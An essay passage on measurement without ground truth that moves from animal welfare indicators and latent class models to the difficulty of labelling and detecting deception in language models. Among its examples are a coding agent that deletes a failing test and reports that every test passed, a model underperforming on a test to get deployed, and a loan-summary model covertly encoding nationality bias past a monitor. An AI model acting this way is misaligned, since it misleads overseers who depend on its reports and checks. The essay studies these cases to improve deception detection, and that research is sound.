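In Browning and Veit's example, the goal is to improve animals' lives and the proxies are signs of stress, such as heart rate and glucocorticoids. Consumers, institutions and public opinion together act as the regulator, rewarding scientists, farmers and policymakers who appear to improve welfare. When animal welfare science began in the late 1970s and early 1980s, many scientists considered it unscientific to talk about animals' feelings, so researchers who wanted others to take the field seriously preferred physiological measures that seemed objective. Browning and Veit argue that reducing stress then became more important than asking what is good for animals, and that this is partly why the field neglected pleasant experiences for so long.

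This history is plausible, but it shows that people neglected what cortisol doesn't measure, not that cortisol became a worse measure of distress as it became more popular. The neglect continues. *How do we measure welfare on farm?* (2026) concludes that current farm assessments still don't capture positive welfare or quality of life over time very well.

Breeding hens for low corticosterone could make the hormone a worse indicator of distress. Suppose a hen's level depends equally on how distressed she is and on how readily her adrenal glands respond, and that the two vary independently. If a breeder selects hens whose levels are 2 units below average, then on average 1 unit will come from lower distress and 1 from less responsive glands. If the chicks inherit the glands but not their parents' luck in avoiding bullies, they will have less corticosterone than ordinary chicks but be just as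 distressed. After several generations of this selection, the new breed could have much less corticosterone than other hens without being any less distressed.

Growth, which people often take as a sign of health, has also become a less reliable indicator in chickens raised for meat. Breeders selected these birds to grow unnaturally fast, and Browning notes that they often suffer deformities and lameness as a result. A heavy meat chicken may therefore be in worse condition than a lighter bird of another breed. This isn't quite proxy failure, because the breeders wanted meat rather than a good welfare score, but it weakened the indicator in the same way.

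Paying farms based on these indicators could also encourage them to change the indicators without improving welfare. A farm that earned a bonus for pigs with unbitten tails could give them straw to root in, or it could cut off their tails and leave them just as bored. A farm that lost money for every pacing animal could sell those animals, which may not be the ones that suffer most. Mason and Latham advise reducing stereotypies such as pacing only by addressing what motivates them. Similarly, training a language model until a deception probe stops flagging it might make the model more honest, or might only change the activations that the probe reads.

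Browning and Veit's remedy is to use a few carefully chosen proxies for different aspects of welfare, since a farm would find it harder to manipulate all of them than one. Researchers have been slow to combine measures even when nobody is paying for a good score. *The application of allostasis and allostatic load in animal species* (Seeley, Proudfoot and Edes, 2022) reviewed 63 publications on allostatic load, the cumulative wear on the body from stress. Researchers who study people usually estimate it with an index of several biological markers, but only six of the 63 publications included one. Most relied on single markers that are more likely to reflect short-term stress.

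The choice of measures matters more than their number. Cortisol, heart rate and movement might all rise when a sow meets a boar, but combining them would still measure only arousal. It would be better to include whether she tries to approach him or get away. If a farm's income depended on the combined score, an inspector could also leave one indicator out of the score and check whether it improved along with the rest.

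## What agreement between imperfect measures can prove

Two indicators that agree are better evidence than one only if they don't make the same mistakes. Suppose 10% of the hens in a flock are distressed, and a test detects 80% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the others. In a flock of 1,000, it will flag 80 of the 100 distressed hens and 90 of the 900 others. A hen that tests positive therefore has a 47% chance (80 in 170) of being distressed.

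The researcher then gives the flagged hens a second test that is equally accurate but whose errors are unrelated to those of the first. It will flag 64 of the 80 distressed hens and only 9 of the 90 undistressed ones, so a hen that tests positive twice has an 88% chance (64 in 73) of being distressed. But if the second test repeats the first one's errors, it will flag all 170 hens again, and the probability will stay at 47%.

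Many real pairs of tests fall in between. If the second test repeats half of the first one's false alarms but still catches 64 of the distressed hens, the probability that a hen positive on both tests is distressed is 64 in 109, or 59%. The researcher sees two positive results in every case, so she can't tell from them which probability is right.

The 88% figure depends on conditional independence. Two tests are conditionally independent if, once we know whether a hen is distressed, knowing one result doesn't help us predict the other. Such tests will still agree fairly often across the flock, because distressed hens tend to test positive on both. Browning's argument for repeating a test with food and then with company similarly works only if the two assumptions would fail for different reasons.

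### Two tests in two populations

These calculations assumed the tests' accuracy was known, but a researcher without ground truth doesn't know it. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that she can sometimes estimate it from the test results alone if she gives both tests to every individual in two populations. Statisticians call models of this kind latent class models because they sort individuals into classes that nobody observes directly. Vets often need them because many animal diseases have no perfect test. According to *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae*, the World Organisation for Animal Health now recommends them for validating diagnostic tests.

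Let *p* be the share of a flock that is distressed. Each test has a sensitivity *s*, the share of distressed hens it catches, and a false positive rate *f*, the share of undistressed hens it wrongly flags. (Its specificity is 1 − *f*.) If the tests are conditionally independent, the four possible results should occur in these proportions:

- **Both positive:** *p* *s*₁ *s*₂ + (1 − *p*) *f*₁ *f*₂
- **Only test 1 positive:** *p* *s*₁ (1 − *s*₂) + (1 − *p*) *f*₁ (1 − *f*₂)
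- **Only test 2 positive:** *p* (1 − *s*₁) *s*₂ + (1 − *p*) (1 − *f*₁) *f*₂
- **Both negative:** *p* (1 − *s*₁) (1 − *s*₂) + (1 − *p*) (1 − *f*₁) (1 − *f*₂)

The four proportions add up to 1, so one flock provides only three independent numbers, but there are five unknowns. If the tests are equally accurate in both flocks, a second flock provides three more numbers and adds only one unknown, its own share of distressed hens, for a total of six numbers and six unknowns.

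For example, a researcher might give a hormone test (test 1) and a behaviour test (test 2) to 1,000 hens in each of two flocks and get these results:

| | Flock A | Flock B |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 99 | 375 |
| Only hormone test positive | 71 | 75 |
| Only behaviour test positive | 261 | 225 |
| Both negative | 569 | 325 |

Hui and Walter give a formula for the solution. One way to reach the same answer is as follows.

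1. Compare the flocks. The hormone test is positive for 17% of flock A and 45% of flock B, a gap of 0.28. For the behaviour test, the figures are 36% and 60%, a gap of 0.24. Each gap equals (*p*B − *p*A)(*s* − *f*) for that test.
2. Find the excess agreement in each flock. If the results were unrelated, both tests would be positive for 0.17 × 0.36 = 6.12% of flock A. The actual figure is 9.9%, an excess of 0.0378. In flock B the excess is 0.375 − 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.105. Each excess equals *p*(1 − *p*)(*s*₁ − *f*₁)(*s*₂ − *f*₂).
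3. Divide each excess by the product of the two gaps, 0.0672. The accuracy of the tests cancels out, leaving *K* = *p*(1 − *p*)/(*p*B − *p*A)² for each flock. Here *K*A is 0.5625 and *K*B is 1.5625.
4. Solve for the two prevalences. Their difference is 1/√(1 + 2(*K*A + *K*B) + (*K*B − *K*A)²) = 1/√6.25 = 0.4. Their sum is 1 − (*K*B − *K*A) × 0.4 = 0.6. So 10% of flock A and 50% of flock B are distressed.
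5. Go back to the gaps. For the hormone test, *s* − *f* = 0.28/0.4 = 0.7. Since it is positive for 17% of flock A, *f* must be 10% and *s* must be 80%. The same steps give the behaviour test a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%.

Taking the negative square root in the fourth step gives a mirror-image solution, in which 90% of flock A is distressed and the hormone test flags 10% of distressed hens and 80% of the others. The results fit both solutions equally well. To choose between them, the researcher has to assume that at least one test is better than guessing.

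Hui and Walter's own example used results from two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, in 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 people from a sanatorium in Missouri. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. The sanatorium study had also given both tests to 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been proven by growing the bacteria. Among those patients, the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%.

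The agreement is close, but it covers only missed cases, not false alarms. It is also a little surprising that the method did so well, because the Mantoux and Tine tests both rely on a hard swelling on the arm. Hui and Walter say that independence is reasonable when tests have unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test.

### What the method assumes

The method needs three assumptions: the prevalences differ, each test is equally accurate in both populations, and the errors are conditionally independent.

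A researcher can partly check the first assumption, because if it holds, the share of positive results should differ between the flocks. There are infinitely many solutions if the prevalences are equal, and the estimates will be imprecise if they are close. If 14% of flock B had been distressed instead of 50%, the expected gap between the flocks on the hormone test would have been 2.8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.7.

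Equal accuracy across flocks is harder to guarantee, because whatever makes one flock more distressed may also change how a test works. A test based on foraging, for instance, will work differently on bare wire than in deep litter. Simulations in *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (Toft, Jørgensen and Højsgaard, 2005) showed that when a test's sensitivity differs between populations, the estimated sensitivity can be biased towards its value in the population with more disease, because that population supplies most of the data on sensitivity.

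The third assumption can be false without the results showing it. If both tests detect arousal perfectly but don't respond to distress at all, and 20% of flock A and 60% of flock B are aroused, the two tests will agree on every hen. The method will then estimate that 20% of flock A and 60% of flock B are distressed and that both tests are perfect, even if arousal has nothing to do with distress.

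Tests don't have to agree perfectly for this to happen. Suppose that 70% of distressed hens and 30% of undistressed hens are aroused, and that each test detects 90% of aroused hens and wrongly flags 10% of calm ones. The tests are then poor measures of distress, with a sensitivity of 66% and a false positive rate of 34%. But the method will estimate 90% and 10%, the rates for detecting arousal, because arousal explains why the tests agree.

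The researcher can't find the mistake by checking the model's fit, because a model with six unknowns will normally fit six proportions exactly. If she added a third flock, or a third test that also responds to arousal, a good fit would no longer be guaranteed, but the model would still fit well because its assumptions are true of arousal.

### Checks against known answers

Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, shows that these models often overstate accuracy. Under fairly general conditions, their estimated error rates are no higher than the true ones and may be much lower. The model finds the class that best accounts for the results, which may not be the one the researcher had in mind.

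One of Spencer's examples is a study of 666 people who took three hearing tests and also had their hearing assessed by a trusted method. The model estimated the first test's false positive rate at 12.9%, but the true rate was 40.1%. It also estimated that the test missed 15.9% of people with impaired hearing, when the test actually missed 33.6%.

Another study asked 954 graduates of the University of Maryland about bad grades in three ways. The university's records showed who had received a D or an F. The model estimated that only 2.1% of those people failed to admit it when asked directly, but the records showed that 26.2% did. Presumably many of those who had forgotten a bad grade, or wanted to hide it, gave the same false answer however the question was worded. The model would then have treated them as people with good grades. Its estimates of false positives were close to the truth, since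 few people falsely report a bad grade.

Researchers have applied the Hui-Walter method to criminal trials, with judge and jury as the two tests and burglary and car theft as the two populations. They estimated from 411 trials that judges would acquit 1.2% of guilty defendants and juries 19.2%. But the judge and jury hear the same witnesses, so a convincing liar could mislead both. Spencer points out that the model also doesn't account for differences in the difficulty of cases and the strength of the evidence.

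### What vets do when independence is doubtful

Toft and colleagues showed that, in general, collecting more data can't replace the assumption of independence, however many tests or populations a researcher adds. Each flock's results are a mixture of two sets of proportions, one for distressed hens and one for undistressed hens, and another flock only provides another mixture of the same two sets. Unless independence or some other assumption restricts those sets, many different pairs could have produced all the mixtures.

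Veterinary researchers therefore usually relax the assumption that tests err independently only where they have a reason to. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of sheep and goats, used two antibody tests and two tests for the bacterium itself. It allowed the errors of the antibody tests to be correlated, because both measure the same biological process, and did the same for the two bacterial tests, but it treated the antibody tests as independent of the bacterial ones. These choices are judgements about biology that can't be derived from the test results alone.

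Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, note that adding terms for dependence can create too many unknowns for the data to determine a unique solution. Most researchers deal with this by using Bayesian models, which combine the data with a prior, a statement of which values seemed plausible beforehand. When the data alone cannot determine the answer, the answer depends partly on the prior.

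*STARD-BLCM* (Kostoulas, Nielsen and colleagues, 2017) sets out what such studies should report. Their summary, *Reporting guidelines for diagnostic accuracy studies that use Bayesian latent class models*, recommends that researchers describe the model's assumptions, justify their priors and show how different priors change the results. Researchers should also explain what the latent class means, given what the tests detect. A study of African swine fever, *Modeling the accuracy of a novel PCR and antibody ELISA*, does this well. It combines tests for viral DNA with tests for antibodies, and defines its latent class as an infection that has lasted long enough for antibodies to form while the virus is still present. By the same standard, a researcher who used only cortisol and heart rate would have to explain why her latent class was distress rather than arousal.

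*Accuracy of Tests for Diagnosis of Animal Tuberculosis* (Gomez-Buendia, Pozo and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 papers containing 71 analyses. In 69% of the analyses, researchers allowed for dependence between tests, most often because a skin test and a blood test detect the same kind of immune response. But in seven of the 25 papers, researchers did not check how much the priors affected the results.

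Statistical checks for dependence cannot fully replace this kind of reasoning. In *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues found problems with using tests of fit to detect dependent errors. Allowing for dependence from the start is safer, but it may leave a wide range of possible answers. In *Comparison of three Mycoplasma bovis antibody ELISAs*, a study of calves, the preferred model used no prior information and estimated one test's sensitivity at 69%, with an interval from 37% to 95%.

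The best remedy is outside information about the truth. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, which plans a trial of a cattle tuberculosis test, suggests starting with a small study that uses a trusted reference test, even if imperfect, and using the results to improve a larger Hui-Walter study. No such reference test exists for feelings.

### Classifiers and panels of language models

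Machine learning researchers have borrowed the method to estimate how accurate classifiers are on unlabeled data. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) treats classifiers as the tests and subsets of the data as the populations. If there is only one population, the paper proposes using a statistical model to split the data into two. The split would provide the extra equations, but it wouldn't make the classifiers' errors independent.

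Language models that judge other models' work seem to be far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and estimated the number of effectively independent votes as *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*), where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. For nine judges with a correlation of 0.39, the estimate is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above about 2.6.

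All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only about 2.7 independent votes. Using models from different companies didn't solve the problem, since in each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies. A latent class model didn't solve it either. It was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. It beat the majority vote on only one of three other datasets, where it recovered about a tenth of the accuracy lost to correlated errors.

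Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that without independence or some other restriction, a panel's answers put no limits on how common a property is. The judges might answer the same way whether or not the property is present, so any prevalence from 0 to 100% would fit. Calibration, meaning outside evidence of a judge's accuracy, can narrow that range. In their example, GPT-4 labelled 56.2% of 1,000 replies as toxic. A comparison with experts' labels suggested that it correctly labels at least 75.5% of toxic replies, so no more than 0.562/0.755, or 74%, could be toxic. A similar calculation, using the share of harmless replies it labels correctly, gave a minimum of 47%. The experts' figure was 65%. This was a fairly easy test, because the calibration came from the same replies.

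Applying a calibration from one set of cases to another also relies on the equal-accuracy assumption, which may not hold. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can depend on the record of actions it reviews, so they cannot in general be carried over from one AI agent to another.

Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) considers every evaluation of the judges that is logically consistent with their answers. If two judges disagree on 40% of yes-or-no questions, for example, one of them must be wrong each time, so their error rates must add up to at least 40%, whether or not their errors are independent. But if they never disagree, they could both be right about everything or wrong about everything.

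Agreement between two deception probes trained on the same labels may be weak evidence that either one detects deception. If the labels record whether an instruction told the model to play a deceptive person, both probes may learn to detect role-play, even if they use different layers of the model. Both would then flag a model that was innocently writing a villain's lines, and the second flag would add little to the first. A researcher who applied the Hui-Walter method to two sets of transcripts with different amounts of role-play could then get excellent accuracy estimates for both probes, even though neither was detecting deception. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes in similar ways, so their results don't provide 2,000 independent pieces of evidence. A second measure would add more if it did not depend on the same labels and the researcher could explain why role-play would not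 cause the same error in it.

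## Why deception in a language model is hard to label

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers lack clear examples of strategic deception for testing deception probes. They focus on strategic deception because a model that deceives strategically may behave well whenever it detects a possible test. Developers can find other misleading habits, such as flattery, by reading a model's outputs, and can then train the model to stop.

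Bad labels can make the wrong probe look better. Suppose a test has 100 honest replies and 100 that the researcher labels deceptive, but only 40 of those are strategic deception and the other 60 come from models playing a part. A probe that detects strategic deception perfectly, and nothing else, will score those 60 no higher than the honest replies, so its AUROC will be 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. If the prompts for all 100 replies labeled deceptive contain the word "deceive" and the prompts for the honest ones don't, a probe that only detects that word will have an AUROC of 1.

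### Reflexes and strategies

Smith and colleagues adapt a set of levels from a 1986 book on deception in animals and people, edited by Mitchell and Thompson.

| Level | What causes the false impression | Animal or person | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | A feature the deceiver cannot switch off | A stick insect looks like a twig | An image generator makes pictures that a second network cannot tell from real ones |
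| Conditioned | An innate or learned response to a cue | An opossum plays dead when threatened | A model gives wrong answers to anyone called Alice, because developers trained it to |
| Complex | An expectation about what someone else will believe | A poker player bluffs | A model does badly on a test because it reasons that this will get it deployed |

Complex deception, the only strategic kind, can look just like conditioned deception. For example, a dog whines at the door, its owner lets it out because she thinks it needs the toilet, and it plays in the garden instead. The dog may want her to believe something false, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. If she looks openly sceptical and the dog goes on whining in the same way, it is probably not thinking about what she believes.

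Researchers have trained models to misbehave only when a particular phrase appears in the prompt. Such a model might be hiding an intention until it sees the phrase, but follow-up work suggests that it may just respond to the phrase automatically. Another model learned to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decided whether to approve them. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of the disfavoured nationalities more critically. The monitor did not catch this, but the model may not have represented what it was doing as concealment.

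A language model's words alone often don't show whether it is being deceptive. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (*From Hallucination to Scheming*, 2026) imagine a model that falsely tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. The model may lack accurate information, have learned in training to agree with users, or have a goal that the user's false belief would serve. The researchers would want evidence of three things before calling the statement strategic: that the model has a goal, that it represents misleading the user as a way to reach that goal, and that it chose the statement for this reason.

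Researchers can look for such evidence by changing the information the model has about its listener, much as the owner did with the dog. If the model lies only when the listener could not find out, the lie is less likely to be a reflex. But each behaviour needs a separate investigation, and the method works only if the model believes the altered prompt.

### Models that play a part

Developers train chatbots to act as honest assistants, so researchers who need examples of deception often put the model in a story that calls for it. MASK, a set of scenarios for measuring models' honesty, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House. Only the agent knows that there has been an incident, and the President asks whether there was a breach.

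Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that the facility was completely secure. MASK would count this as dishonest because it contradicts the prompt. However, Gemini also described the agent's rigid posture and the adrenaline in the agent's veins, as if it were writing a novel. If Gemini was writing fiction, it wasn't trying to deceive anyone, even though its character lied to the President.

Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would be likely to meet prompts like these in real use. All except Gemma, a smaller model, rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real software. When asked what job the writer of each prompt probably had, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed AI safety or machine learning researcher for MASK prompts but rarely for the real ones. The question itself may have made the model more likely to treat the prompt as a test, so these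 answers don't show how it would have treated the prompt otherwise. The novelistic details are better evidence, because Gemini produced them before anyone raised the subject.

A model can also give a false answer without trying to hide that it is false. In one test, the model is given a multiple-choice biology question, told that the correct answer would help the user build a weapon, and asked to reply with a single letter. The test's designers expected a model that picked a wrong letter to be deceiving the user. But Gemma 3 27B often picked a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to frustrate the user's plan. It may have been looking for a way to refuse while still giving a letter, or it may have been trying to deceive the user and failed to conceal it. The designers have since made the prompts less heavy-handed.

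The labelling procedure may miss a falsehood even when a reply clearly contains one. In another MASK scenario, a church has rodents and a visitor asks whether the staff know. The model's reply correctly stated that they did, but added a made-up reassurance that the animals stayed well away from the sanctuary. MASK labelled the reply honest because its procedure checks only whether the staff knew. Such errors matter less for the benchmark's original purpose of comparing how honest different models are overall.

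### Prompts that change what a model believes

Researchers often establish what a model believes by asking it in a neutral setting. If it gives a different answer under pressure, they label that answer a lie. This assumes that the pressure didn't change the belief.

Smith and colleagues tested that assumption by giving Gemini standing instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company. They later told it that it could stop role-playing and asked it to describe itself. Gemini almost always gave its real identity when asked this after a MASK scenario, but it usually kept claiming to be Qwen after the Qwen instructions. It changed that answer only after long questioning with convincing evidence, or after prompts like those people use to get around a model's safeguards. Smith and colleagues conclude that the instructions probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, its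 claim to be Qwen was an honest mistake, and a test built from such claims would contain no deception.

Another explanation is that Gemini was obeying its instructions. The researchers counter that it readily dropped the act when they had told it to "pretend" to be Qwen or had given it an obviously fictional identity. This comparison doesn't quite settle the question, because an instruction to pretend implies a pretence to drop. A model simply given the name Qwen might treat the invitation to stop role-playing as irrelevant.

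Other experiments suggest that a model can play a character convincingly without adopting its beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin. They used a truth probe, a classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones, to score false claims that the figure would have believed. The average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05. When told that many experts disagreed, the model stood by such a claim 14% of the time.

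More intensive training in a character's values and outlook had a larger effect. The scores rose by about 0.12, and the model defended the claims 62% of the time. So "role-play" can mean either that a model is imitating a character's voice or that its outlook has partly changed, and the right label may differ between the two cases.

A conversation can also greatly change a model's internal representations without any training. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) replayed role-playing conversations to a Gemma model. The activations that usually distinguish factual from non-factual answers reversed for questions related to the conversation but stayed roughly the same for general questions. Gemma might have changed its beliefs about the related questions, or the activations might track what is appropriate to say in the conversation.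 Either way, a researcher can't check whether the model still holds a belief by asking about something unrelated, such as the capital of France.

### Wants, beliefs and actions

People often explain behaviour by what someone wants and believes. We can often guess a dog's wants, beliefs or actions from the other two. For example, a dog that wants food and goes to an empty bowl probably expects to find some there. Smith and colleagues use this reasoning, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, to attribute beliefs to models. On this view, a model has a belief to the extent that assuming it does helps us predict its behaviour.

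The method works better for animals because we know roughly what they want, which is usually to feed, flee, fight or mate. In the tests of eye white in cattle, it was reasonable to assume that a hungry cow wanted the food she could see. Nobody knows which goals, if any, explain what a language model does. Its training rewarded accurate predictions, but that doesn't show that it wants to predict accurately, just as evolution doesn't show that a cow wants to spread her genes.

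A model's beliefs also seem to depend more on context than an animal's do. A researcher who tells a model that nobody is watching may change its belief about being watched, prompt it to act out a story, or give it a real opportunity to lie. All of these could produce the same reply.

The most convincing evidence of deception is often an action that contradicts what someone has said. If a man says he has no money and then buys a car, the purchase shows that he lied. A chatbot that only talks can contradict itself, but it is hard to tell which of its statements reflects what it believes. Agents that use tools are easier to judge. If a coding agent deletes a failing test and then reports that every test passed, the deletion is evidence that it knew about the failure, although it may have learned the whole routine as a reflex.

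Deception is hard to label in animals too. Scientists still disagree about how much dogs understand of what others believe. They can't wipe a dog's memory and repeat an experiment with one detail changed, but they can do this with a language model as often as they like. Even then, several combinations of goals and beliefs may predict the model's behaviour equally well, and there may be no further fact about which is correct.

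### Lies as a simpler target

Researchers could avoid some of these questions by trying to detect knowing falsehoods, statements the model makes while believing them false. They would not have to show that the model wanted to mislead anyone, and such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception. But researchers would still have to know what the model believes. A model that gives Alice wrong answers may know they are wrong, or training may have taught it that the right answer is different for Alice. It is also unclear whether lines in a story count as false.

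Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, ask whether language models have beliefs to detect. Sceptics say that a model only predicts which words are likely to come next, so it has no need to distinguish true from false. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a goal with the means of reaching it. An investor may care only about profit, but accurate beliefs about companies help her make more of it. Tracking what is true could similarly help a model predict text. Whether any model does this is, in their view, largely a question for experiments.

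In their own experiments, they trained probes on true and false statements about several subjects, using activations from LLaMA 30B, an early open model. The probes classified 81–83% of new scientific statements correctly, but only 37–41% of negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Accuracy on the negated versions rose to 53–60% after further training that included the original scientific statements and negated statements about companies.

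These results count against the probes, but they don't show that the model had no beliefs. A probe trained on uncontroversial facts could learn to detect many properties other than truth. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a shorter version of the paper, suggests "commonly believed", "easy to verify online" and "socially acceptable to assert". Researchers can't easily rule these out by adding disputed statements, because they wouldn't know which ones to label as true. Negation is easier to deal with, and later researchers have trained truth probes on both affirmative and negated statements.

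Economists can offer people bets to find out what they really think, but a model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose looking inside the model for something that plays the role of a belief. They set four requirements, which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** It should usually be right about things the model is in a position to know.
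- **Coherence.** If it marks a statement as true, it should mark the negation as false.
- **Uniformity.** It should work in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use.** The model should rely on it when deciding what to write.

This is a stricter standard than Smith and colleagues use, because they would attribute a belief to a model whose behaviour fits that belief, even if nothing inside the model corresponds to it. A chess program, for example, may often play a certain kind of attack because its search keeps finding such moves, without having any internal feature that stands for that attack. If deception in a model were like this, researchers could label every case correctly and still have nothing consistent for a probe to find.

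### Misleading people without lying

A detector of knowing falsehoods would also miss deception that doesn't involve any. In an American perjury case, a lawyer asked a Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had once had one in Zurich. This was true, but it falsely suggested that he had never had a personal account.

Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested whether three small open models could deceive without lying when told to. Each model answered 97 questions by choosing from three replies: one honest, one false, and one misleading but not false. For a question about what hippopotamuses eat, the misleading reply was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. Gemma chose the misleading reply 50 times, and 74 times when the prompt included two examples. Llama chose it 34 and 67 times.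 Mistral chose it only 16 and 22 times, fewer than the roughly 32 expected from guessing.

Berger then trained truth probes on about 6,200 true and false statements, presented either alone or as answers in short dialogues, and ran the probes on all three kinds of reply. The table gives the share of replies each probe flagged.

| Model | Training material | False replies | Misleading replies | Honest replies |
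|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Single statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama | Dialogues | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma | Single statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma | Dialogues | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral | Single statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral | Dialogues | 65% | 82% | 19% |

Probes trained on single statements flagged far fewer misleading replies than false ones. The misleading replies weren't false, so missing them is hardly a fault in a truth probe, but it would be a mistake to use such a probe to detect all deception. Mistral's results deserve less weight because its probes classified only 61–66% of ordinary statements correctly.

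Training the probes on dialogues helped them detect misleading replies in all three models, even though the dialogues contained only true and false answers. Berger suggests that the probes may have learned something about deceptiveness. They may also have learned to detect answers that don't fit the question, such as a remark about predators in reply to a question about hippopotamuses. Researchers could check this by including irrelevant replies that would mislead nobody.

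Berger acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show the models intended to mislead anyone. The models were choosing from a list under instructions, and the probes read replies written in advance. But there is a gap in what truth probes measure, and existing tests do little to expose it. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks and found that all 50 test for fabricated claims, nine test for omissions, and only three touch on misleading statements that are technically true.

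Follow-up questions might solve part of this problem. Smith and colleagues suggest questioning a model after each test and running a falsehood detector on its answers. If the lawyer had asked Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a personal account, he would have had to admit it, lie or avoid the question again. But the questioner has to know what to ask. Berger proposes a more direct approach: searching the activations for the model's representation of its listener's beliefs.

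### Other sources of labels

If a model writes in its reasoning that it plans to mislead the user, the label is usually clear. But a researcher who labels all the remaining replies honest will mislabel any deception that the model didn't write about. A probe could then score well by detecting written plans to deceive, and the test would not show whether it can detect deception when the plan is unwritten.

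Researchers can also try to train a known belief into a model, for example by training it on invented documents that treat a false claim as fact. They still have to check that the model believes the claim, because the training sometimes fails, especially with implausible claims. They would ordinarily check by asking the model, but its answers are weak evidence if they have also trained it to hide the belief. They can address this by choosing a belief that affects other behaviour. For instance, a model that believes the user is a woman may adapt its advice even if it won't say why. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving say that many earlier model organisms (models trained to have a known property) don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. They built new ones to address this.

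Natural cases avoid the artificial stories, and an agent's actions during a task may reveal what it believes. But a natural case can have many more explanations than a controlled one, and Smith and colleagues thought in 2025 that models might not yet deceive strategically in natural settings at all. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues cite a security incident, reported by AISI in August 2026, as an example of AI manipulating real people to advance its objectives. Even in that case, someone would have to investigate whether the model was reasoning about what those people believed.

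A probe trained on simple lies might also detect strategic deception, and simple training examples have worked surprisingly well elsewhere in machine learning. Smith and colleagues don't rule out such a probe, but they argue that nobody could currently confirm that it works.

One proposed test needs no labels for individual statements. Two equally capable models play a game in which lying helps, and only one of them gets the detector. Without the detector, each should win about half the time, so if the player with it wins clearly more often, the detector is useful. A detector could still succeed by learning something specific to the game, such as which player has the role that calls for lying, so it would have to work in other games too.

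### Uses for a narrower detector

A detector can be useful even if it doesn't detect strategic deception. A bank using the loan model would want to know if the model was covertly using nationality in its summaries, whether or not it planned to. Smith and colleagues accept this. They say that a detector for some clearly specified behaviour in current models would be a useful target and harder to fake, and may be far more feasible to build.

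Von Klinski and colleagues choose such a target on purpose. They ask a model each question five times in its ordinary role as a helpful assistant, keep the questions it consistently answers correctly, and count any later answer that contradicts those answers as a lie. A model playing a flat-earther counts as lying when it says the earth is flat, even though the statement fits the character. They accept that this isn't a clear example of deception, but point out that users see the same false claim whatever the reason for it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a still narrower label, counting a reply as a lie only if the model had instructions to deceive and got a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right.

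These definitions let researchers label replies without deciding what the model intended, and they may suit a company that wants to catch false answers before customers see them. But a good score supports only the use that the definition fits. A developer deciding whether to withdraw a model because a probe has flagged it as possibly plotting against its overseers would need evidence that the probe detects plotting, which examples involving flat-earthers can't provide.

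## How well probes do when researchers construct the labels

In the animal experiments, researchers tilted a rat's cage or withheld a goat's food because they presumed the animal would dislike it. Researchers who test deception probes similarly put a model in a situation where they presume it will deceive, and label its replies accordingly. A probe's AUROC therefore measures how well its scores agree with that presumption.

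### Instructions to be honest or deceptive

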